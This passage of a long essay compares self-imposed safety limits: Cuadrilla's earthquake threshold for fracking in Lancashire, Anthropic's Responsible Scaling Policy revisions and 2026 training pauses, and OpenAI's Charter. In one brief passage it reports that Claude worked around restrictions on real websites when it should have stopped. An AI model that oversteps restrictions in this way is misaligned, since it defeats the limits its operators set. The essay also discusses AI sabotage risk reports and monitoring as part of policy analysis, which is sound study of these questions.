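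The delay exposed millions of people to the risk, and thousands of them or their families sued. Berenson noted that Pfizer would face no such lawsuits over torcetrapib, because the drug had never reached the market and its trial patients had signed forms accepting the risks.

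## The earthquake limit for fracking in Lancashire

Unlike Merck, which had no preset limit once Vioxx was on sale, the shale gas company Cuadrilla had to stop pumping fluid underground whenever an earthquake at its site near Blackpool, in north-west England, exceeded magnitude 0.5. The British Geological Survey, a public research body, measured the earthquakes and published the results. Cuadrilla's halts show how a numerical limit works when an outsider does the measuring, but they are not evidence that companies keep promises they make freely, because the government imposed the limit as a condition of the work.

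### How pumping causes earthquakes

Shale can hold a great deal of gas, but its pores connect too poorly for the gas to flow into a well. In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a company pumps water and sand into the rock at high pressure to crack it. The cracks grow through tiny earthquakes at their tips, as the British Geological Survey's *Seismic Activity at Preston New Road* explains. The energy of the pumping limits the energy of these earthquakes, so they are generally small.

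A bigger earthquake usually needs a fault, an old break in the rock that natural forces may already have brought close to slipping. Friction holds the two sides in place. Fluid that seeps into the fault pushes the sides apart and weakens the friction. New cracks can also squeeze the surrounding rock enough to make a fault slip even if the fluid never reaches it. When the fault slips, it releases strain that built up long before anyone drilled there.

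Local magnitude (ML) measures an earthquake's size as the logarithm of the largest movement on the recording, corrected for distance. Each extra unit means ten times the ground movement and about 30 times the energy. The ground close to a magnitude 2 earthquake moves about 0.4 millimetres. On the same scale, the movement at magnitude 0.5 would be about 0.013 millimetres, much less than the width of a hair. People seldom feel earthquakes below magnitude 2.

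Small tremors are useful as warnings because earthquakes follow a regular pattern, the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*

Here *N* is the number of earthquakes of magnitude *M* or more, *a* reflects how active the area is, and *b* is usually close to 1. If *b* is 1, about one in every hundred tremors of magnitude 0.5 or more should reach at least 2.5. In *Recent scientific advances in the understanding of induced seismicity from hydraulic*, a review for the British Geological Survey, Baptie, Segou and colleagues (2022) advise great care in using the law to predict the larger events.

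Under a "traffic light" rule in Lancashire, Cuadrilla could work normally while tremors stayed below magnitude 0 and had to proceed with caution between 0 and 0.5. Above 0.5 the light was red, and the company had to stop pumping at once, reduce the pressure in the well and watch for further tremors for at least 18 hours.

### Preese Hall and the choice of 0.5

The government set the limit after Cuadrilla's first attempt at fracking. In 2011 the company fracked Preese Hall, Britain's first dedicated shale gas well, and caused a magnitude 2.3 tremor that people nearby felt. Fracking stopped while scientists studied the risk. Cuadrilla's consultants proposed a limit of magnitude 1.7, but three experts who reviewed their work for the government recommended 0.5. Ministers adopted the lower figure when they allowed fracking to resume in December 2012. They also required companies to avoid known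 faults and to record the natural level of earthquakes before starting.

A seismometer reading was enough to require a halt, but the Oil and Gas Authority, the industry's regulator, decided whether fracking could restart. During each pause, it compared the tremor's location, size and ground motion with a fracture plan that Cuadrilla had written in advance. The regulator and the Environment Agency both had to approve that plan, according to the Oil and Gas Authority's *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road suspended* (2019).

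### The halts at Preston New Road

Cuadrilla began fracking at a new site, Preston New Road, on 15 October 2018. That morning its chief executive, Francis Egan, told BBC radio that the work would not cause earthquakes, according to DrillOrDrop (2019), a news site covering onshore drilling. The first tremors came three days later. Six exceeded magnitude 0.5 in 2018, and nine more had done so by 28 August 2019, during work on a second well.

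| Date | Magnitude | Halt and restart |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2018 | 0.76 | 18-hour pause; Cuadrilla pumped again the next day |
| 27 October 2018 | 0.78, just after pumping ended | Another pause; the regulator later let work continue |
| 11 December 2018 | 1.5, after pumping had stopped | The regulator had cleared a restart by 13 December |
| 14 December 2018 | 0.9 | At least 18 hours; the regulator let work continue, and it ended on 17 December |
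| 21 August 2019 | 1.6, with no pumping under way | 18-hour pause; Cuadrilla pumped again by 23 August |
| 23–24 August 2019 | 1.05, then 0.53 | Cuadrilla stopped and never resumed |
| 24 August 2019 | 2.1 | Pumping had already stopped |
| 26 August 2019 | 2.9 | The regulator suspended fracking at the site |

The regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, described the first two halts in *Minor seismic events recorded in the Preston New Road area* and in a notice the next day, *Update minor seismic events recorded in Preston New Road area*. Smedley's *Cuadrilla Resumes Fracking* reports the December restart, and the Environment Agency's *Preston New Road Groundwater Monitoring Data Q3 2019* gives the closing date for 2018.

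Cuadrilla and the British Geological Survey sometimes reported slightly different magnitudes for the same tremor. On 21 August 2019, Cuadrilla put the evening's main tremor at 1.55 and the Survey put it at 1.6, according to DrillOrDrop (2019). Both figures were far above the limit, so the difference did not matter. Cuadrilla never suggested that the tremors were unrelated to its work, but it refused to disclose all the days it had fracked in 2018, so outsiders could not compare the tremors closely with the pumping until the daily logs came out.

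The halts were frequent but mostly short. In 2018 the regulator repeatedly concluded that the tremors were in line with the geology Cuadrilla had described in its plan, and work went on. The Oil and Gas Authority's *Update on hydraulic fracturing operations at Preston New Road site* reported this after four tremors above the limit. The pauses were meant to give the regulator time to check whether something unexpected was happening underground. The rule did not require a permanent halt after every breach, though a critic could call this slowing down rather than stopping.

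### The largest tremor came after the pumps had stopped

The magnitude 2.9 earthquake struck at 8.30 am on Monday 26 August 2019. Baptie and colleagues date the last round of fracking to 23 August, almost 72 hours earlier, while the Oil and Gas Authority's *Summary report of the scientific analysis of the data* dates it to 22 August. The ground moved roughly 250 times as much as in a tremor at the limit. More than 2,000 people reported what they had felt, and from these reports the British Geological Survey's *Induced seismicity update at Preston New Road, Lancashire* (2019) rated the shaking as "slightly damaging". Later modelling for the regulator estimated that such an earthquake would cause superficial damage to about 52 buildings.

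A trailing event is a tremor that occurs after pumping has stopped. It can happen because fluid already in the rock can keep spreading and raising the pressure on a fault. Baptie and colleagues cite research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of fracking tremors occur during pumping, so stopping prevents many of them, but the largest can still come afterwards.

The fault responsible did not appear in the surveys made before drilling, and it lay at an angle that made it very easy to set off. The fault behind the 2018 tremors, at a well about 200 metres away, had received more fluid but produced less shaking. Cuadrilla could therefore follow the rule against fracking near known faults and still pump fluid into a dangerous one. According to Baptie and colleagues, nobody can find every fault capable of a magnitude 3 earthquake in advance, even with the best data.

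Grant Hocking, an American fracking specialist, told DrillOrDrop (*Fracking earthquakes are unpredictable and some will damage buildings*, 2020) that data from a small test on 13 August should have made the regulator shut the well down before the main work began. If he was right, the rule's weakness was that it required a halt only for tremors, when other measurements might have given earlier warning. The regulator, however, found that nobody could yet predict accurately how a site would respond to fracking, and that measures to reduce tremors had shown "only limited success".

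The regulator asked Cuadrilla for more data before it would consider a restart. On 30 September the company began removing its fracking equipment, according to the Oil and Gas Authority's *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road update* (2019). It had completed seven of about 45 planned stages.

On 2 November 2019 the government announced a moratorium on high-volume fracking in England. It said that fracking disturbed residents and that the earthquakes could not be predicted. Before then, a company with an approved plan could frack until a tremor forced it to stop. Now the government would refuse consent by default, and a company that wanted to resume would have to provide considerable new evidence that fracking could be safe and cause minimal disturbance.

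### The argument over the number

Before the work began, Egan had denied that there would be any earthquakes. Once earthquakes were being listed on a public website, the industry argued instead that the limit was too low and asked for a review of the traffic light system. The regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, announced a study of the 2018 data in its *Onshore update*, but said that this "is not a review of the traffic light system".

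The industry had a reasonable case. Britain has several hundred natural earthquakes of magnitude 1 or more every year, and nearly all go unnoticed. Quarry blasting can shake the ground about as much as a small earthquake. UK Onshore Oil and Gas, the industry's trade body, pointed out in its *Statement on the micro-seismic events in Lancashire yesterday* (2019) that people do not normally feel tremors below magnitude 2. Cuadrilla compared the 1.6 tremor to a large bag of shopping dropping to the floor. Other regulators were much more lenient. Since 2015, companies in the Fox Creek area of Alberta, Canada, have had to stop only at magnitude 4.0, with an amber stage from 2.0. The ground moves about 3,000 times as much at 4.0 as at 0.5.

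The narrow gap between amber and red was another problem for Cuadrilla. If *b* is 1, nearly one in three tremors that reach magnitude 0 will also reach 0.5, so a company can expect only a couple of amber warnings before a red one. In Alberta, only one in a hundred tremors that reach amber should also reach red. Baptie and colleagues cite research recommending a gap wide enough for a company to change its methods before it has to stop.

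The regulator replied that the 0.5 limit was meant to be below the level at which tremors cause harm. Tom Wheeler, its director of regulation, called the rules "deliberately cautious" after the 1.5 tremor of December 2018. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Cuadrilla stops hydraulic fracturing in Bowland shale* (2018), the regulator said that tremor would have had to be more than 30 times greater to risk even superficial damage. The limit is set low because tremors can get stronger after fracking stops, as they did in August 2019.

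Alberta's limit would also have suited Lancashire poorly. Fox Creek is thinly populated, while EMSC, a European earthquake centre, places the 2.1 tremor 6 kilometres from Blackpool, which it lists with a population of 239,000. Research described by Baptie and colleagues found that earthquakes between 3.5 and 4.5 at Preston New Road would probably cause significant structural damage. A red light at 4.0 could therefore have come on after the damage was done. The regulator's 2020 summary stressed the importance of keeping earthquakes below about 2.5.

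A limit of 1.5 is harder to dismiss. It would have prevented nearly all of Cuadrilla's halts in 2018 and still stopped work on 21 August 2019. But it would not have required a halt after the 1.05 tremor on the night of 23 August, and Cuadrilla might have pumped more fluid towards the fault before the 2.1 tremor the next night. Nobody can say how much difference that would have made. The right limit depends on seismology, but also on whether the aim is to prevent only damage or alarm as well, and on how much risk people should accept.

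Setting a precise limit did not remove the pressure to keep fracking. Cuadrilla could not dismiss a seismometer reading the way DuPont could say for years that its condition had not been met, so the fracking industry tried to change the limit, as some AI developers have since changed the thresholds in their own policies. The regulator kept the limit at 0.5 throughout the work at Preston New Road, which it could do because Cuadrilla had no power to change the rule.

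### The moratorium since 2019

Cuadrilla said in *OGA Preston New Road 2 Seismicity Studies* (2020) that the regulator's new reports should allow the government to review the moratorium "in a new light". It also pointed out that the largest tremor was likely to have caused little damage.

The better opportunity came when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, making gas scarce and expensive. After pressure from a few Conservative politicians, the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, ordered a scientific review that April, according to DrillOrDrop's *Fracking review sent to ministers* (2022). He asked the British Geological Survey whether forecasting had improved since 2019 and whether the "safe" thresholds were still right. "We want to be led by the science," he wrote in BEIS's *Shale fracturing review letter to BGS*.

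The resulting review by Baptie and colleagues offered little support for a restart. They reported some progress in forecasting, but predicting large earthquakes remained "a scientific challenge", and geologists knew too little about shale elsewhere in England to say that it would be safer. The government published the review on 22 September 2022 and lifted the moratorium the same day. By then Liz Truss was prime minister, and her ministers argued that the energy crisis justified accepting more risk and disturbance. The scientific evidence had not changed when her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium about five weeks later, before anyone had fracked a well.

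The moratorium was still in force in late 2026. It covers fracking for shale gas that uses more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in a single stage or 10,000 in total. *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (Hayhurst, 2026) reported that companies want to carry out smaller operations at three sites in Yorkshire and Lincolnshire. The energy minister Martin McCluskey told MPs there was "no clear evidence" that such work causes tremors people can feel. Alison Hume, the Labour MP whose constituency includes one of the sites, said there was strong evidence that it carries the same risks. Claire Young, a Liberal Democrat, called the volume limit arbitrary and wanted the law to define fracking by its purpose and effects. Companies would find it harder to design an operation to avoid such a definition, but it would leave more room for argument about what counts as fracking.

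The government introduced an Energy Independence Bill on 4 November 2026. Holder (2026), in *Energy Independence Bill*, described it as intended to block fracking permanently. Ministers had earlier promised something narrower. In a written answer to Parliament, *Fracking* (Whitehead, 2026), the energy minister Lord Whitehead said that the Bill would prevent new licences, while the moratorium would continue to apply to existing ones. MPs were still considering the Bill in December. The moratorium is government policy, not an Act of Parliament, so a new government could lift it as quickly as Truss did.

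## Anthropic's promise to pause training

Unlike Cuadrilla, which could complain about its earthquake limit but not change it, Anthropic wrote its own limits. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It has since revised the policy eight times, dropping that promise in February 2026. Nine months later it delayed training anyway, without citing the policy as the reason.

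### The wording of 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by summarising the company's 2023 commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safety and security measures would keep the risks acceptable. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic was to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

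In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said any pause in training would be temporary, lasting until its safety procedures had caught up. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Few others who make such promises prepare to keep them in this way. DuPont, for example, shelved its search for CFC substitutes.

Anthropic called its levels AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, after the biosafety levels that govern laboratories working with dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems that pose no serious danger, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023. A model needed ASL-3 protection if it could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to act on its own. This protection meant stronger barriers to misuse and to theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher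 levels largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need, but it promised to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3.

### Who decided

Under the second version of the policy, Amodei, as chief executive, and the responsible scaling officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. The responsible scaling officer was a senior employee whose job was to see that the company followed the policy. The two reported their decisions to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors.

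The same two people proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the trust, but consultation did not give the trust a veto. The trust's wider power over the company is also limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

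The monitoring committee in a drug trial can't overrule the sponsor either, but its members work elsewhere and see results the sponsor doesn't. At Anthropic, the people who ran the tests, judged the results and proposed changes to the rules all worked for the company, which would lose from a pause.

### The shortfalls of 2024 and the third level in 2025

When Anthropic adopted version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it published a list of ways it had not followed the first version to the letter. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the tasks specified for testing whether a model could work on its own, but had not amended the policy to match. Some tests had not used basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In one field, the company had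 not designed its tests to give the promised margin of warning before a model became dangerous. The policy defined that margin as a sixfold increase in the scale of training.

The late tests hardly matter, but the weak methods can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely and judged that all the shortfalls had posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for publishing them, since outsiders could not easily have found them. But its remedy was partly to loosen the rules. It lengthened the interval between tests to six months and concluded that it had needed "more flexibility".

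The policy's most serious test came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could help a novice obtain a weapon. It applied the safeguards even though it had not established that the model had this ability. This followed the 2023 promise, which put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to go ahead.

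The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not pause. They included classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material on weapons. Anthropic later wrote that the need to comply with ASL-3 had pushed it to develop these, and that it had met the standard at a reasonable cost. This statement is the best evidence that the policy changed the company's behaviour.

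Eight days before that release, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard it was about to meet. The standard already did not require protection against theft by one kind of insider, a highly sophisticated employee controlled by a foreign state. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, extended this exemption to sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote, and it may have had good reason to make it, because hardly any company can reliably stop a skilled employee with privileged access. The timing is still awkward, because under the old footnote Anthropic might have had to delay the model or admit that its security fell short.

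The promise to define ASL-4 by this point fared worse. In March 2025 Anthropic had adopted a much less specific commitment to re-examine its thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards. In February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, it wrote that its higher levels were still "largely undefined".

### Version 3.0

By then another threshold was close. If a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, version 2.2 required Anthropic to make a written case that the model would not pursue its own aims to harmful effect. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and rested on more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

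Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It removed the commitment to pause when safeguards lag and divided what remained into two lists. The first contains the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do. The second covers what it believes every developer would have to do to keep the risks from advanced AI under control, and Anthropic does not commit to taking those measures alone.

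Anthropic now sets out its own plans in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. The first entries included research into unconventional ways of protecting information, and central records of AI development that other AI systems would search for signs of misconduct by staff or models. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments" and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which estimates the danger from its models and describes any gap between its protections and those it recommends for the industry. It must bring in outside reviewers in some circumstances. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an online summary, if a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. In most cases, a worrying result that might once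 have required the company to stop now requires it to write about the result instead.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), "Commitments Related to Competitors", contains what is left of the pledge. According to Time magazine's report when the policy came out, Anthropic promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It also promised to delay development if its leaders both considered the company ahead in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant.

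Both conditions depend on the opinions of the people whom a delay would hurt. Developers lead on some measures and trail on others, and Anthropic cannot see its rivals' unreleased models, so its leaders could sincerely doubt that they were far enough ahead. In Carlsmith's terms, this is a promise to burn a lead, and it no longer applies once keeping it would mean dropping out of the race.

Version 3.0 was a smaller change on this point than it looked, because a footnote had allowed Anthropic since October 2024 to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. To use this exception, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The new policy made competition the normal reason for not pausing rather than an exception, and Anthropic no longer has to wait for a rival to do something reckless.

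### The company's reasons and the replies

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer in practice than on paper. For example, the biology tests could not establish whether the risk was high or low. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results made a weak case for action. Governments had also moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

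The last reason was that one company might be unable to reach the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a study in which RAND, a research institute, described a security standard that could resist the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it would meet them easily, but it decided that this would undermine the purpose of the policy and that it was more honest to change the commitment before reaching those levels.

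That describes the difficulty fairly, but it is a strange reason to remove a promise to pause. A company that can always build adequate safeguards never has to stop. The promise matters only when a model needs protection that nobody can yet provide, which is the situation Anthropic had now identified.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz made a different complaint, that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. Anthropic can answer that it had always called the policy a living document and had followed its procedure for changing it. Both are right, since the rules allowed the amendment and people who had taken the promise at face value had a weaker commitment than they thought.

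Anthropic behaved much better than Philip Morris, which kept repeating a promise it had no intention of keeping. Anthropic announced and explained the change to its 2023 pledge, and made it before declaring that any threshold requiring a pause had been crossed. The pledge is therefore best described as "rewritten before it was tested", although it was close to being tested.

### The case for and against stopping alone

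Anthropic justifies version 3.0 by arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

In the discussion beneath StanislavKrym's post about the November delay, a commenter called RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on this. Suppose that things go well 80 per cent of the time if Anthropic builds extremely powerful AI in a hurry, and 60 per cent of the time if a rival does. If Anthropic drops out, a rival gets there and the chance is 60 per cent. If it stays in and has a probability *p* of getting there first, the chance is

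0.8*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 + 0.2*p*

This is higher than 60 per cent however small *p* is, so Anthropic should never stop alone. But this calculation ignores the danger that a strong competitor makes the others hurry. If Anthropic's presence lowers everybody's chance of success by an amount *h*, it does more good than harm only if *h* is less than 0.2*p*. For a company with a one in three chance of finishing first, *h* must be less than about 7 percentage points.

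Nobody has measured *h*, but Amodei does not think it is zero. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defended what he calls a race to the top, in which Anthropic adopts good practices and other companies copy them to compete for staff and customers. He said this works better when Anthropic is ahead, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a company running this race also draws its rivals into the race to superintelligence. If even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate, as he believes, spreading them does not make up for that. Every other leading company can also make the same calculation about itself, and each will conclude that it should be the one to carry on.

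Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, made a different argument for a pause in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so neither one American company nor the whole American industry could gain enough time alone. He would still pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain some time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. On this view, even a temporary pause is useful as an opening offer. A pause by one company would send a much weaker signal than the one he proposes, but it would at least show that a leading company can withstand one.

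### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic has amended the new policy four times. In version 3.1, effective 2 April 2026, it stated that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Anthropic pointed out that it had always had this freedom. DuPont was also free to stop making CFCs at any time between 1975 and 1988. The statement may reassure staff that they won't be blamed for a pause the policy didn't require, but outsiders can't use it to predict when Anthropic would pause.

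The same version clarified the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic had described this as AI compressing two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities were advancing twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is probably harder to meet. Progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

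In version 3.2, later that month, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, which moved a little authority away from the managers. In May METR (2026) published original and updated versions of an external review of the February report's section on automated research, and expected Anthropic to amend the public report. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust did not request an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time.

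Version 3.3, of 26 May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists changes to the dates each report covers, to redactions and to governance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still contains the appendix on competitors. That version was current when Anthropic last updated its list on 2 December.

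### A threshold met in November 2026

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic went public, which obliged it to tell investors about its risks. It filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the amendment as disclosing that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. Eight days later, Anthropic said in a second amendment that it had met the threshold.

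The company based this finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. At about the same time, after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, as Ortutay reported. METR's researchers believed that help from AI accounted for much of the speedup.

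Version 2.2 had a very similar threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerates its own development. A developer that reached it would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to keep the weights safe from hostile states. If that version had still been in force in November, Anthropic would have had to show that it had this security or stop training. Version 3.4 required neither. Anthropic had removed that requirement about nine months before it found that it had met one of the most serious conditions in its policy.

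### What Anthropic held back before the delay

The first case, the six-month delay of the original Claude in 2022, came before Anthropic had any written policy.

The next came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding unknown flaws in widely used software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave it to a limited group of companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws before anyone with a comparable model could exploit them. In doing so, the company sacrificed general sales of its most capable model for a time.

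Mythos Preview was also the first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3.0, but Anthropic said in its assessment that the decision to hold back the release did not stem from the policy's requirements. The policy had no threshold for hacking that would have required a hold, so the company acted on its own judgement. This counts in favour of its judgement, but it also shows how easily triggers drawn up in advance can miss the first danger to arrive.

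In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In response to these incidents, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension restricted its testing, not the training or sale of its models.

During the same autumn, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic separately limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The release pause has the same logic as the 2023 policy, under which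 a model waits until its safeguards are good enough. But Amodei presented the standard as one that the company believed in, and he did not cite a published threshold that others could use to check the classifiers.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining to allow time for better security and alignment. In September he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves AI so that work on the risks could keep up.

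The halt ends in January, but Amodei said Anthropic could extend it if the company is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by then. He did not specify what would satisfy it. The promise is similar in form to the second weedkiller promise described earlier, in which the maker decides for itself whether the wells are clean.

He also announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule is meant to slow a loop in which each AI system quickly helps to build a stronger one. The company calls it an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reported that the wait could grow longer over time. Staff may presumably use the new model for safety research in the meantime. Anthropic decides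 which models advance the frontier, but the rule is otherwise more exact than anything else in the announcement, because it specifies what triggers the wait, how long it lasts and which activity it delays. In the same essay Amodei suggested that a law might begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the waits required by the rule hopelessly short. He had earlier compared the AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing that they slow to 50. He now thought the proposal was closer to 85. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that there would be six more generations of Claude before AI reached a critical level of ability, in which case waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. Lifland was less critical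 of the rule. His group's model predicts that, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

In the same model, the six-week pretraining delay has a much smaller effect. Lifland's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Most of the lost time is recovered because Anthropic has postponed only one stage of making one model. Its research continues, so when pretraining starts in January the company may well have better methods than it would have had in November. The delay may do more to protect the weights than Lifland's figure suggests, because nobody can steal a model that does not yet exist.

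The delay may not have been a sacrifice. A commenter called Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on the later stages of training anyway. The company has not published a training schedule that could settle this. Its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, according to Ortutay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors did not seem to treat the delay as a disaster.

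Other evidence suggests that the pause required a real sacrifice. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and the running of models to projects that included alignment. A company that merely had a gap in its timetable would not need to do that. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with access like that of employees, and they would have a fair chance of noticing if pretraining had quietly begun. The announcement also went further than the company's prospectus. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its research. Anthropic did act alone, although six weeks and a 14-day wait are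 small steps.

### Which halts followed from a written trigger

| What Anthropic did | What prompted it | Connection with its written policy |
|---|---|---|
| Held back the first Claude, 2022 | Doubts about safety; fear of starting a race | No policy existed |
| Added ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | It could not rule out dangerous help with weapons | The policy required the safeguards; no halt followed |
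| Withheld Mythos Preview from the public, April 2026 | The model's skill at hacking | Anthropic said the policy did not require it |
| Cut off live internet access in internal evaluations, October 2026 | Unintended actions on real websites | A response to incidents |
| Paused general release of new models, autumn 2026 | Weak misuse classifiers | Same logic as the 2023 policy, but no published threshold cited |
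| Delayed pretraining, November 2026 | A decision to require better security and alignment | No trigger cited |

Only one written trigger clearly worked, in May 2025, and it led to safeguards without a halt. All the halts that did happen were discretionary.

The pretraining delay is the hardest to classify. Anthropic had just declared its research threshold met, and the delay was partly meant to improve the security of the weights, which version 2.2 would have required. The appendix on competitors might also have applied, since it requires a delay if the company is ahead and the risk is significant. But Amodei mentioned neither the threshold nor the appendix when he announced the delay. He attributed it to a recent decision to hold the company to a higher standard, and stressed that no incident had prompted it. The threshold may have influenced the people who made that decision. If so, they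 chose not to present the delay as keeping a promise, which leaves them freer to end it when they like.

The 14-day rule and the January condition are new pledges that are not yet in the policy. Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time. Until Anthropic does so, it can drop them without amending the policy.

Amodei's remark that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely covers far more than any version of the policy did, because it has no exception for competitors and applies to the whole enterprise. But like Philip Morris's promise, it depends entirely on what the company believes. Anthropic has been far more open about the dangers of its product than Philip Morris was. Still, its leaders have built their careers and a very valuable company on the belief that they can make AI safe, and Amodei has named no result that would change their minds.

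## OpenAI's framework and its 2026 pauses

Anthropic removed its promise to pause nine months before it met a threshold that might have required a pause. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, still had a similar rule in August 2026, when it concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might be dangerous enough to trigger the rule. Over the next two months, OpenAI stopped part of its work on Astra, disclosed two halts to reinforcement learning and abandoned the release of another model. The written rule explains the first decision fairly well, but the others much less clearly.

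### The Charter, GPT-2 and the first framework

OpenAI made its first pledge of this kind in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. It worried that developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would leave themselves too little time for safety. If another project with good values and proper concern for safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. *Mission culture values*, a web page that reproduces the Charter, gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI would settle the details with each project case by case.

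The clause's odds and time limit are more specific than DuPont's "reputable evidence", but nobody can measure a project's chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI would also judge whether the rival's values were good enough. A company that believes it is ahead never has to apply the clause. OpenAI has gone on competing with every other leading developer, including Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded to work on safety.

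A later statement, OpenAI's *Our principles*, is looser. In it, OpenAI expects periods when it must work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", but it sets no condition that would oblige it to wait.

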